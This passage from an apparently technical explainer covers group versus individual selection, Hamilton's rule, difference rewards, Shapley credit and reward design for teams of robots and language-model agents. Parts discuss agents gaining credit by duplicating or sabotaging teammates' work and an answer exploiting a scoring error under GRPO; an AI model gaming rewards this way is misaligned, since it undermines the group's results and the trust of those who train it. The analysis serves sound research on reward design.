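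In a further run, cooperation depended strongly on the rewards. Mixed teams first evolved under individual selection for 300 generations, with 5 points for each robot that pushed a large token, and they collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then went back to giving every member 1 point. By generation 500, the teams favoured small tokens and their team scores had fallen significantly. Some cooperation remained because the simple networks could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of token.

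Waibel and colleagues conclude that uniform teams are a safe choice when a task doesn't need specialists, and they advise against mixed teams with team selection. Their tasks gave no advantage to teams whose members do different jobs, so the results can't show which approach is best when specialists matter. The study also left out teams whose members are partly related.

### Hamilton's rule

Partly related groups were the subject of their next experiment, which tested a rule that Hamilton published in 1964. An act that costs the actor c and gives others a total benefit b spreads if

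rb > c,

where r is the relatedness between the actor and those who benefit. In a program, r is the assortment, and the rule matches the condition for proportionate selection given earlier. A contributor in the four-player game loses 0.5 and gives its three teammates 1.5 in total, so contributing spreads if r exceeds one third. R also counts the agent as a member of its own team, so in teams of four it equals 0.25 + 0.75r. An r of one third therefore gives an R of 0.5, the break-even point for individual selection in the earlier table.

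In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated 200 groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could push an item alone. An extra output in its neural network determined whether it kept the reward, worth c, or gave it up so that the seven others could split a reward of b. For 500 generations, the program selected robots by their individual scores.

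The researchers set the relatedness by varying how many copies of each robot went into a group. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, for example, two robots picked at random have the same genes 75 per cent of the time. The experiment combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, with 20 populations for each combination.

The robots evolved to share most of their food in every combination with r above c/b, and to keep most of it in every one with r below c/b. When r equaled c/b, average sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, but the sharing levels of individual populations drifted far apart.

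Hamilton's original derivation assumes that each gene has a small effect, which was not true of these robots. In one treatment, 40 per cent of the tested mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter. The rule still predicted where sharing would evolve. But the experiment was an easier test of the rule in another way. Each shared item was worth the same however many others the group shared, so losses and gains added up, which they often don't in nature.

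The effect of assortment also appears in a simpler design. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with copies of themselves evolved high rates of helping in ten runs of 500 generations. Robots with random partners became efficient foragers and helped less than expected by chance.

### When relatives compete for the same places

Assortment alone is not enough for contributors to spread if relatives also compete with one another to be copied. Suppose each of the two example teams has four places in the next generation and fills them from its own members by individual selection. The better team's higher score then brings it no extra places, so the between-team part is zero. Contributors fall to 37.1 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent when all eight agents competed for all eight places. If every team consisted of identical copies,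 assortment would be perfect, but each agent would leave one copy on average, so contributors could not spread.

Intermediate cases follow the same logic. Suppose fitness depends on how far an agent's score exceeds a reference value that gives weight a to its team's average and 1 − a to the average of the whole pool. Contributors in the public goods game then spread if

R > 1/(2 − a).

The required R is 0.5 when all competition is global and 0.67 when half of it is local. It reaches 1 when all competition is local, so no team structure is good enough.

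*Altruism in Viscous Populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that helping does not always evolve where offspring settle near their parents, though biologists had hoped it would because neighbours are then relatives. In Taylor's model, each patch has a fixed number of breeding places. If fewer offspring leave, neighbours become more closely related, but the extra offspring produced through helping also displace more relatives. The two effects cancel exactly, so helping spreads only if it increases the helper's own number of surviving offspring.

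In the same year, Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin reached a similar conclusion with a computer simulation, in *Can Altruism Evolve in Purely Viscous Populations?* Their altruists formed clusters, but the clusters had nowhere to send their extra offspring. Wilson and his colleagues pointed out that earlier models had allowed altruism to evolve by alternating local interaction with a stage in which the whole population mixed. Both robot experiments worked this way, because the robots foraged in small groups but competed with the whole population to become parents.

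*Cooperation and Competition in Pathogenic Bacteria* (Griffin, West and Buckling, 2004) tested the idea with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. These bacteria release a molecule that gathers iron, and nearby cells can use the iron whether or not they make the molecule. The researchers varied relatedness by starting each culture from one strain or from two. To create global competition, they pooled the cultures before choosing the founders of the next ones, so that more productive cultures supplied more founders. To create local competition, they took the same number of founders from every culture.

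Cells that made the molecule did best when relatedness was high and competition was global. High relatedness helped them less when competition was local. Placing agents on a grid with each copy next to its parent will probably cause the same problem, because it produces both assortment and local competition.

### Whether group selection and kin selection are one process

Hamilton's explanation of altruism is called kin selection because relatives are the most common source of assortment in nature. Biologists have argued for decades about whether kin selection differs from group selection. ProSocial World's *Multilevel Selection Initiative*, which promotes the group view, says experts still debate how the two are related.

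The frameworks agree in the public goods game. Under individual selection, the between-team part outweighs the within-team part when R exceeds 0.5, which is equivalent to r exceeding one third. In 1975, Hamilton used Price's equation to express his own rule in terms of groups.

Traulsen and Nowak argued in 2006 that group selection is nevertheless a distinct process. In their model, individuals reproduce according to their payoffs, a group that becomes too large sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears. With weak selection and rare splitting, cooperation is favoured if

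b/c > 1 + n/m,

where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. Lehmann, Keller, West and Roze replied in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (2007) that they could derive all of these results from kin selection.

Critics of this equivalence say it depends on how we define costs and benefits. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued in 2010 that kin selection calculations work only under restrictive assumptions, and more than a hundred biologists signed a reply the following year. Van Veelen and colleagues (2012), in *Group Selection and Inclusive Fitness Are Not Equivalent*, argued that some models of group selection cannot be expressed in terms of kin selection if the game itself fixes the benefit b and the cost c.

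The objection is strongest in games with thresholds. In the game that Huynh and colleagues gave to language models, the target is 120 units. Adding 2 units is worth a great deal to the group when the pot is at 118 but nothing once it has reached 120, so there is no single b to put into the rule. Defenders of the rule can calculate the average benefit in the current population, and the rule then gives the right direction of change. But that average shifts as the population evolves, so the rule no longer predicts the outcome from the game alone. The 2011 robot experiment doesn't help resolve this, because its payoffs were additive by design.

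The dispute matters less for engineers because, even if the same equation covers both, they can choose who plays with whom separately from what the program copies. Waibel and colleagues varied these two choices independently.

### Evolving prompts

In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) compared individual and group selection on prompts, the written instructions for language-model agents. According to Huynh and colleagues, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but remained prosocial under group selection.

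*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more mixed result for strategies written by language models. In groups of four, group selection partly rescued cooperation in a public goods game and a shared-resource game, but not in a collective-risk game.

If a language model writes each new version of a prompt, the population may drift towards whatever that model tends to write, even without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this concern about an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, and adds a neutral condition without selection to measure the drift. The drift is less of a problem when comparing individual and group selection if the same model rewrites the prompts in both, because the model's tendencies alone can't then cause a difference between them.

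### Competition between teams

Team selection shifts the competition from individuals to teams. If the number of places for teams is fixed, the teams' expected numbers of copies add up to a fixed total, by the same proof as for individuals.

Whether this new competition does harm depends on whether teams can affect one another's scores. Muir's families lived in separate cages, so a family could do better only by laying more or surviving longer. Suppose instead that each firm in the earlier two-firm market is a team whose members share its profit. Copying the better team then spreads higher outputs, as it did with single firms, until both teams earn nothing, even if the members of each team cooperate perfectly.

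### The cost in evaluations and variety

Team selection also gets less information from the same amount of testing. The 1,000 robots in the 2009 experiment could provide 1,000 different scores for individual selection, but only 100 for team selection. Each team had ten trials of three minutes, which adds up to 50 hours of simulated team time per generation and about 1.7 years over a run of 300 generations. Doubling the number of teams would provide more candidates for selection but also double the simulated time.

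Each trial gives more information about a string when the team is uniform, because all ten robots test the same one. But uniform teams test fewer strings, so the population may settle on a mediocre solution before finding a good one. Waibel and colleagues recommend using many uniform teams to prevent this.

Robots with the same genes can still take on different jobs if they start in different positions, or if each uses a different part of a shared genome, as the cells of a body do. Another approach, called cooperative coevolution, gives each job its own population and builds teams by taking one agent from each. A goalkeeper, for example, then competes only with other goalkeepers, not with its teammates. But the designer has to divide the task into jobs beforehand, and a goalkeeper's score still depends on the rest of its team.

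## Individual rewards that carry the group's payoff

A designer can separate a goalkeeper's contribution from the rest of the team's by comparing the result of a match with what the team would have achieved with an ordinary goalkeeper, or with none. If a program uses this difference to choose which agents to copy, each agent has its own score, and selection can still favour the agents that do most for the group.

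### The difference reward

An agent's difference reward is the group's score minus the score it would have had if a fixed default had replaced the agent's action. If G is the group's score, z is what all the agents did, z<sub>−i</sub> is what everyone except agent *i* did and c<sub>i</sub> is the default, then

D<sub>i</sub> = G(z) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>).

In the public goods game, the default action can be keeping the unit. The group's total is 7 in the round with three contributors. If one of them had kept its unit, the total would have been 6, so each contributor's difference reward is 1. The free-rider did keep its unit, so replacing its action with the default changes nothing, and its difference reward is 0. The table shows the result of proportionate selection when the four players are the whole pool.

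| What the program compares | Contributor's reward | Free-rider's reward | Contributor's fitness | Free-rider's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.857 | 1.429 |
| Group's total | 7 | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 1.333 | 0.000 |

The difference reward reverses the ranking, so a player now gains copies by contributing its unit instead of keeping it. Mixing each score with the pool average could not reverse the ranking at any weight. Selection is still zero-sum, since the fitnesses add up to 4 in every row. If all four players contributed, each would have a difference reward of 1 and leave one copy on average.

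The choice of default affects how strongly selection acts. If the default is contributing, contributors get 0 and the free-rider gets −1, and proportionate selection cannot use negative scores unless the program shifts them first. If the default removes the player and its unit from the game, a contributor gets 2 and the free-rider gets 1, because even a free-rider's own unit counts towards the total. Contributors then leave 1.143 copies each and the free-rider leaves 0.571. Contributors score 1 point more than the free-rider in all three cases, so methods that use only the order of the scores give the same result each time.

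### Two requirements for a good reward

The difference reward comes from work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer on groups of learning agents. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the wonderful life utility and sets out two properties an agent's reward should have. The reward should be factored, meaning that whatever raises it also benefits the whole system, and learnable, meaning that the agent can easily learn to increase it.

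Agogino and Tumer define the first property exactly in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*. Agent *i*'s reward is factored if, for any two situations that differ only in what agent *i* did, the reward is at least as high in the first as in the second exactly when the group's score is. Every difference reward is factored, whatever the default, because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's action, so changing that action changes the reward and the group's score by the same amount. An agent's own score is not factored in the public goods game, where keeping the unit raises that score by 0.5 and lowers the group's total by 1.

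The group's total is factored too, but it is hard to learn from because it changes whenever any agent changes its action. Subtracting the second term usually removes much of this noise. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a group's rewards generally cannot be both factored and completely free of noise from other agents. The paper also describes the aristocrat utility, a difference reward that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default. If a player contributes half the time, it gets +0.5 when it contributes and −0.5 when it doesn't. The aristocrat utility is easier to learn from but harder to compute.

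### Rovers that share a map

Agogino and Tumer tested the difference reward on simulated rovers that explore a plane with points of interest. The closer a rover gets to a point, the more information it collects, but only the closest rover's observation counts towards the group's score. If a point yields 4 units to the closest rover and 3 to the next closest, the closest rover gets a difference reward of 1 for that point, because the group would still have had 3 without it, and the other rover gets 0.

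In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, most experiments had 30 rovers and 30 points. Each rover had its own population of ten neural networks. The program usually picked the best network, mutated it, drove the rover with it for 15 steps and scored it. It then put the network back into the population and deleted the worst one. Each network therefore competed only with others in the same rover's population.

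The researchers compared three rewards: the group's score, the information a rover collected regardless of the others, and the difference reward. The difference reward led to the highest group score for every number of rovers from 5 to 70, and its advantage grew with more rovers. Rovers rewarded for their own observations crowded around the same valuable points. In a world where points kept appearing and disappearing, their group score rose at first and then fell. Rovers rewarded with the group's score kept improving, but slowly.

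Agogino and Tumer report gains of up to 400 per cent over rovers that learned from the group's score. They measured only the improvement over rovers that move at random, so the difference in total information was much smaller.

Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used the difference reward in cooperative coevolution, with a separate population for each place in the team. It improved the teams' results by up to 50 per cent, and by up to 75 per cent when combined with a "hall of fame" of good earlier teams. In one task, the agents had to spread out, and the group's score was the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. Removing an agent often raises this average, which makes removal a poor default because it rewards the group for having fewer members. Colby and Tumer argue that removal always raises the average,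 but removing an agent that is far from a tight cluster lowers it. They replaced the missing agent with an imaginary one at a fixed distance from its neighbour.

### Agents on the same team in one pool

The guarantee that a difference reward is factored applies to one agent changing its action while the others stay the same. A selection step within a team makes a different comparison, between two agents in the same round. Write G<sub>−i</sub> for the group's score with the default in place of agent *i*. The group's actual score then cancels out:

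D<sub>i</sub> − D<sub>j</sub> = (G − G<sub>−i</sub>) − (G − G<sub>−j</sub>) = G<sub>−j</sub> − G<sub>−i</sub>.

Selection favours the agent whose absence would lower the group's payoff most, however well the group is doing. In the public goods game, that agent is always a contributor. In the two-firm market, it is the firm that produces more, up to an output of 6.

Suppose the default is to produce nothing, and both firms produce 4 units, earning 32 together. Either firm alone would also earn 32, so both difference rewards are 0. If the first firm moves to 5, their joint profit falls to 27. The second firm alone would earn 32 and the first alone would earn 35, so the difference rewards are −5 for the first firm and −8 for the second. The first firm is 3 points ahead, the same lead it had when the program compared profits. Output therefore drifts to 6 units each, where the firms earn nothing,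 even though every reward is factored.

Either of two changes to the selection pool prevents this. The program could add a second market in which both firms still produce 4, so their difference rewards are 0. The other three firms then average −2.67, and the firm at −5 falls behind. The program could instead keep a separate population for each firm, as Agogino and Tumer did for each rover. All candidates for the first firm then face the same rival, which produces 4. Their best response is to produce 2, which brings the joint profit to 36, the maximum for this market.

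### When two agents do the same job

Suppose a team of robots earns 10 points if at least one of them holds a gate open. If two robots hold it, removing either one would leave it open, so each gets a difference reward of 0. A third robot that does nothing also gets 0. Selection on this reward therefore doesn't favor the two robots holding the gate over the idle one, and may copy idle robots until none holds the gate.

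Each of these zeros is correct on its own, because a second robot at the gate adds nothing, but together they wrongly imply that both robots could leave. If the gate instead takes two robots to move, each gets 10, and their rewards add up to twice what the team earned. A robot that pushes alone gets 0, so selection doesn't reward the first robot that tries.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit so that it adds up to the group's gain. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, and give each one the amount by which the score rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders of joining. For a set N of n agents, with v(S) as the score of a smaller group S, it is

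φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

If either robot can hold the gate alone, the first to arrive gets 10 and the second gets 0. Each robot arrives first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

| Situation | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One robot is enough, and only one holds the gate | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
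| One robot is enough, but both hold the gate | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| The gate takes two robots, and both hold it | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |

The Shapley value separates robots that hold the gate from idle ones, which always get 0. But the last two rows look the same, so the designer can't tell from them whether the team could spare one of the robots. In the public goods game, where contributions add up, the Shapley value agrees with the difference reward and gives each contributor 1 and each free-rider 0.

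The Shapley value takes far more computation than difference rewards. Difference rewards require the team's real score and one alternative score per agent, or 11 scores for a team of ten. Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every possible group of members, which means 1,024 scores for a team of ten and more than a billion for a team of 30.

Programs therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses them to divide credit among the actions in one run, and estimates them from simulated alternatives. It keeps the alternatives consistent with what the real run revealed about chance events. If a robot succeeded partly because its wheels happened to grip, they should also grip in the alternative run, so that the comparison doesn't mix the robot's contribution with its luck.

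### Making others look less useful

An agent can gain from either kind of credit by duplicating a teammate's work. Suppose one agent finds sources, which is worth 4 points to the team, and another checks the answers, which is worth 2. If the checker starts repeating the finder's searches, it has less time to check, so its checking is worth only 1 point and the team's total falls from 6 to 5.

| | Team's total | Difference rewards (finder, checker) | Shapley values (finder, checker) |
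|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own job | 6 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| The checker also repeats the searches | 5 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 |

Under the difference reward, the checker loses 1 point and the finder loses 4, because the team could now find its sources without the finder. This is the spite effect again, but with measured contributions instead of scores. If the two agents compete for two places under proportionate selection, the checker's fitness rises from 0.67 to 2.

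The Shapley value also reverses the ranking, though less sharply, and the checker's fitness rises to 1.2. But the checker's credit rises from 2 to 3 while the team's total falls, so the Shapley value is not factored. It credits the checker for being able to do both jobs alone, whether or not the team needs it to.

Using separate populations for finders and checkers solves the problem for the difference reward but not for the Shapley value. Under the difference reward, a checker that repeats searches gets 1 point, while one that only checks gets 2. Under the Shapley value, the checker that repeats searches still does better. This arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but whether evolving agents would discover it depends on the task and on how easily one agent can do another's work.

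*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for teams of language models and is more optimistic. It argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit, and that an agent gains nothing from sabotage because it shrinks the total to be shared. The first claim is true of the difference reward but not of the Shapley value. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that identical contributions share their Shapley credit equally. The contributions it studies are several answers from one model rather than the work of separate agents, but the proof relies on general properties of the Shapley value.

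The claim about sabotage holds in simple cases. If the checker spoiled 2 points of the finder's work whenever both were present, each would lose 1 point of Shapley credit, and the checker's fitness would fall to 0.5. But the paper considers only an agent's own credit, and under selection an agent can also gain when its rivals' credit falls by more than its own.

### Credit in teams of language models

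*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. To measure a worker's contribution, SHARP hides that worker's output, has the team answer without it, and subtracts the new score from the original one. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the worker's credit is 1, 0 or −1.

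In one example, the question was what share of the world's Jews belonged to the largest group in 1931. The planner gave the correct answer, 92 per cent, with a worker's search but guessed 85 per cent without it, so the worker got a credit of 1.

The name SHARP refers to the Shapley value, which the paper says its method approximates. But the method computes a difference reward, because the program only removes one worker at a time from the full team. If two workers find the same fact, both can get no credit.

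In SHARP, each worker's total reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for using tools correctly. The planner gets a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The program compares each role's reward across eight attempts at the same question, not with its teammates' rewards, and all the roles share one set of weights. SHARP therefore provides evidence about how well agents learn from difference rewards, but it doesn't test what happens when teammates compete to be copied.

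With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. The best competing method, MATPO, which rewards every agent for the team's result, averaged 30.81. SHARP led by 3.76 points on MuSiQue, which also supplied the training questions, but by only 0.19 on FRAMES. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so 3.76 points is about eight questions. The paper's headline gains of 23.66 and 14.05 per cent are larger because they compare SHARP with the average of several systems, some untrained.

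The researchers also removed parts of the credit and tested the result on MuSiQue.

| Who gets individual credit | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Planner and workers | 50.76 |

Together, the two kinds of credit produced more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Training also raised the share of worker calls with positive credit from 11.03 to 12.96 per cent and lowered the share with negative credit from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. More than 80 per cent of calls still made no measurable difference. Some were probably useless, but others may have duplicated useful work, and a difference reward does not distinguish between the two.

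The extra runs roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. But the trained teams wrote shorter answers, averaging about 8,300 tokens (pieces of text) per question instead of 9,100.

The credit is also only as accurate as the score used to compute it. Another question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet. Without that worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". This was evidently the benchmark's reference answer, because the paper presents the worker as an example of a harmful one.

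### Scoring a group by its weakest member

A designer can also change how a group is scored, without measuring what each member contributed. *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2022) gave every member of a group the score of its worst-performing member. An extended version, *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, appeared in 2025.

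Four agents started in the corners of a 16-by-16-tile room filled with food and had 100 steps to collect it. They could move, beep to one another and hand food over. The experiment compared three rewards, each giving all four agents the same score: the average, the smallest or the largest of the amounts they collected.

A genetic algorithm evolved 100 agents for 50,000 generations under proportionate selection. Groups contained either four copies of one agent or four agents drawn at random from the population. Each combination of reward and group type had 40 independent runs. Groups of copies collected the most food when the reward was the average or the smallest amount, with no significant difference between the two. All other combinations collected significantly less.

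The choice of reward had more effect on how the agents divided the food. Groups of copies shared it almost equally when the reward depended on the smallest amount any agent got. When it depended on the largest amount, one agent typically ended up with most of the food. The researchers suggest that the others either kept out of its way or gave it their food.

The second experiment used Q-learning in a smaller room of 8 by 8 tiles, fully visible to the agents. Either one policy controlled all four agents or each agent learned its own. The single policy collected more food under all three rewards. With it, rewarding the average or the smallest amount again beat rewarding the largest, and rewarding the smallest again gave the most equal division. The 2025 article adds a task in which agents cross an intersection, and reports that the weakest-member reward also made results more equal and improved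 group performance there.

The abstract of the 2025 article also claims that these agents did better than purely selfish ones. The experiments don't support this, because they included no group in which each agent was rewarded for its own food. Rewarding everyone for the largest amount isn't a selfish reward, since an agent can increase its reward by giving its food away.

A weakest-member reward is still a shared reward, so it can guide selection only if the program compares different groups. It can also make cooperation harder to start. The lowest and average scores in the four-player public goods game are as follows.

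| Number of contributors | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

A single contributor raises its group's average but gives the group the lowest possible score under the weakest-member reward. Under that reward, a group needs at least three contributors to score higher than a group with none. Groups of identical copies avoid this problem because they go straight from no contributors to four. The problem could not arise in the foraging experiments, because an agent there could collect food without help from the others.

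### What the designer has to know

Each of these rewards requires different information about the group.

| Reward | What the program must be able to score | Scores needed for one round with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score | The whole group | 1 |
| Weakest member | Each agent separately, on a common scale | 10 |
| Difference reward | The group, and the group with a default in place of each agent | 11 |
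| Exact Shapley value | Every possible smaller group | 1,024 |

The common scale is easy to find when every agent collects food. It is much harder to find when agents do different jobs, because a designer has to decide how many saves by a goalkeeper are worth one goal by a striker.

Difference rewards and Shapley values don't need individual scores, but the group must still produce a meaningful result when some members are missing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs of language models in which a thinker reasons about a problem and a solver gives the answer. The method can measure the thinker's contribution by letting the solver answer alone. Without the solver, there is no answer to score, so the method gives the solver a different reward, based on both the team's result and the solver's result when it works alone.

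A simulator can produce the missing scores by running the round again. Outside a simulator, the designer needs a model of what would have happened. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reviews ways to assign credit in systems of language-model agents, including trained models that judge each step, language models used to identify the agent at fault, and repeated runs with edited messages. It concludes that these methods require extra models, labels or runs, and can still identify the wrong agent.

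An approximation of the difference reward is sometimes enough. *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, by Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, proposes that agents estimate the group's score from local information when they don't know the whole state or how the score works. The rovers needed even less information, because their difference reward depends only on the closest and second-closest rover to each point. In a world 75 units wide, rovers that could detect others only within 4 units did almost as well with this reward as rovers that knew every other rover's position. But performance dipped at a range of about 10 units, so more information didn't always help. Agogino and Tumer explain that a shorter range makes the reward less noisy but also less closely aligned with the group's score, and at 10 units the loss of alignment outweighed the reduction in noise.

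## Agents that learn while they are being selected

In population-based training, an agent can learn from one measure, its inner reward, while selection compares agents on another, the outer score. A designer can therefore combine an inner reward that is easy to learn from with an outer score that measures what the group achieves. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a team reward but create social dilemmas.

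Agents can also inherit the inner reward. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) describe animals this way, with evolution slowly changing what they find pleasant or painful and each animal quickly learning to get more pleasure and less pain. They call a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness, meaning its survival and reproduction. When agents evolve together, each agent's fitness depends on what the others do, so an aligned reward may not stay aligned.

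Running both loops takes a lot of computation, because agents must learn from an inner reward before it can be evaluated. Abrantes and colleagues avoid the outer loop by rewarding simulated agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies of those genes in relatives. They report that this produced more capable agents than a leading evolutionary algorithm did in two simple environments.

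### An evolved reward for winning

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used both loops to train agents to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. The team with more flag captures after five minutes wins. The final result alone gives little information about which of an agent's thousands of actions helped. But the game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own rule for turning these points into an inner reward.

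A population of 30 agents played thousands of matches in parallel, as both teammates and opponents. Each agent learned from its inner reward. Selection was based only on winning, and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward rules. Teammates always get the same result from a match, but each agent played many matches with different partners, so selection could still distinguish between them.

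Baseline agents that learned only from winning made no progress, and those with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below the evolved population. On average, two of the evolved agents captured 16 more flags per game than two human players. The evolved agents also had a new kind of memory system, so we can't credit the whole improvement to their rewards.

In Capture the Flag, one team's win is the other's loss, so the designer wants agents that lower their opponents' chances of winning. The same training system needs a different outer score if all the players could do well together.

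### Evolved rewards in two social dilemmas

Wang and colleagues used a similar system for Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only while somebody cleans the aquifer, and for another game, Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and stop growing back once a patch is bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the group collects fewer apples. In both games, players could tag one another, in which case the tagger lost 1 point and the tagged player lost 50.

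Each of the 50 agents in the population learned from its own points plus an inner reward. A small neural network, the reward network, calculated this inner reward from the points all five players had recently earned. In the network's input, the value of an apple fell by 2.5 per cent per step, halving in about 27 steps. Depending on its weights, a reward network could make other players' apples rewarding or unpleasant to an agent.

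The experiment compared three arrangements:

- With no reward network, agents learned only from their own points.
- With individual reward networks, each agent had its own, and selection copied it according to that agent's points.
- With shared reward networks, all five players in a game used the same one. These networks formed a separate population, and selection copied them according to the group's total points. It still copied the networks that chose the agents' actions according to individual points.

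The program matched players either at random or by how cooperative they had recently been. It measured cooperation in Cleanup by the time an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's points fell below the group's average. The researchers did not combine assortative matching with shared reward networks.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Fell to 0 points | About 400 points |
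| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | High | High |
| Shared | Random | High | High |

A group in Harvest gets a total of 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible. Shared reward networks did about as well as both individual networks with assortative matching and an earlier reward that researchers had designed by hand to discourage inequality.

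The four-player public goods game shows why these combinations might differ. Suppose each agent learns from a mixture of its own score and the group's average, and inherits w, the weight on the average. An agent with w above two thirds learns to contribute. If three agents have w = 0.8 and the fourth has w = 0, the three contribute and score 1.5 each, and the fourth contributes nothing and scores 2.5. Selection on individual scores then spreads w = 0, and agents stop learning to contribute.

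If all four agents in a group share the same w, none can exploit a teammate's reward. A group with w = 0.8 earns 8 and a group with w = 0 earns 4, so selection on group totals favours w = 0.8. Assortative matching has a similar effect, because agents with w = 0.8 mostly meet one another and score 2 each. But matching can't help if all agents have w = 0, since each still learns to keep its unit regardless of its partners. This is probably why assortative matching failed without reward networks.

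Even with shared reward networks, selection copied the action-choosing networks that earned more individually, which could have favoured free-riders. But each copy kept learning from the shared reward. Selection also began only after 4 million steps (4,000 games), so learning had plenty of time to change behaviour.

Players tagged one another more in Harvest when they had individual reward networks than when they shared one based on recent points. The spite effect is unlikely to explain this. With each tag, the tagger loses 1 point and the tagged player loses 50. This lowers the average of the other 49 agents in the selection pool by 1.02 points, so the tagger gains almost nothing relative to them. If the pool had been only the five players in a game, the average of the other four would have fallen by 12.5 points.

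The evolved reward networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it seemed to be enough for an agent to find other players' apples rewarding. In Harvest, the networks combined large positive and negative weights, and Wang and colleagues suggest that preventing overharvesting required a more complex reward. Reward networks that used the points players expected to earn, instead of the points they had recently earned, were generally worse and less stable.

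These results depend on the reward networks receiving every player's exact points. The published error bars show differences among agents in a population, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

### Comparing attempts with a group average

Selection isn't the only process that compares scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models that dates from 2024, compares several answers to the same prompt. As *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it, the model writes n answers, which receive rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub>. Each answer's advantage is

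A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average reward and s is the standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by s.

The advantages always add up to zero, but this competition is harmless if the answers are independent, because one answer can't change another's reward. Mitchell's robot routes competed for copies in the same way.

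Subtracting an average also leaves the direction of learning unchanged on average. Policy gradient multiplies each reward by ∇ log π(a), the change in the model's weights that would make action *a* more likely. If we subtract a baseline b that doesn't depend on the action, its expected effect is

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) b ∇ log π(a) = b ∇ Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives this proof and notes that it can fail if the baseline depends on the action. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains a language model by having it play games against a copy of itself, uses a baseline that doesn't depend on the action.

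GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, but this only makes the update smaller. For any group,

r<sub>i</sub> − r̄ = ((n − 1)/n) × (r<sub>i</sub> − the average of the other rewards).

With eight independent answers, and without the division by s, the expected update is seven eighths as large and points in the same direction.

A faulty reward can still affect the other answers. Suppose seven correct answers earn 1 point each, and an eighth earns 9 points by exploiting an error in the scoring. The average is 2, so the seven correct answers get negative advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring each answer in two ways and reducing the influence of rewards that appear unreliable.

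### When the compared agents share an environment

Now suppose the n rewards come from n agents playing the same game together. The equation for r<sub>i</sub> − r̄ still holds, but the other agents' rewards now depend on what agent *i* did, so we can no longer treat their average as a constant. If each agent has its own weights and we leave out the division by s, the expected update for agent *i* is

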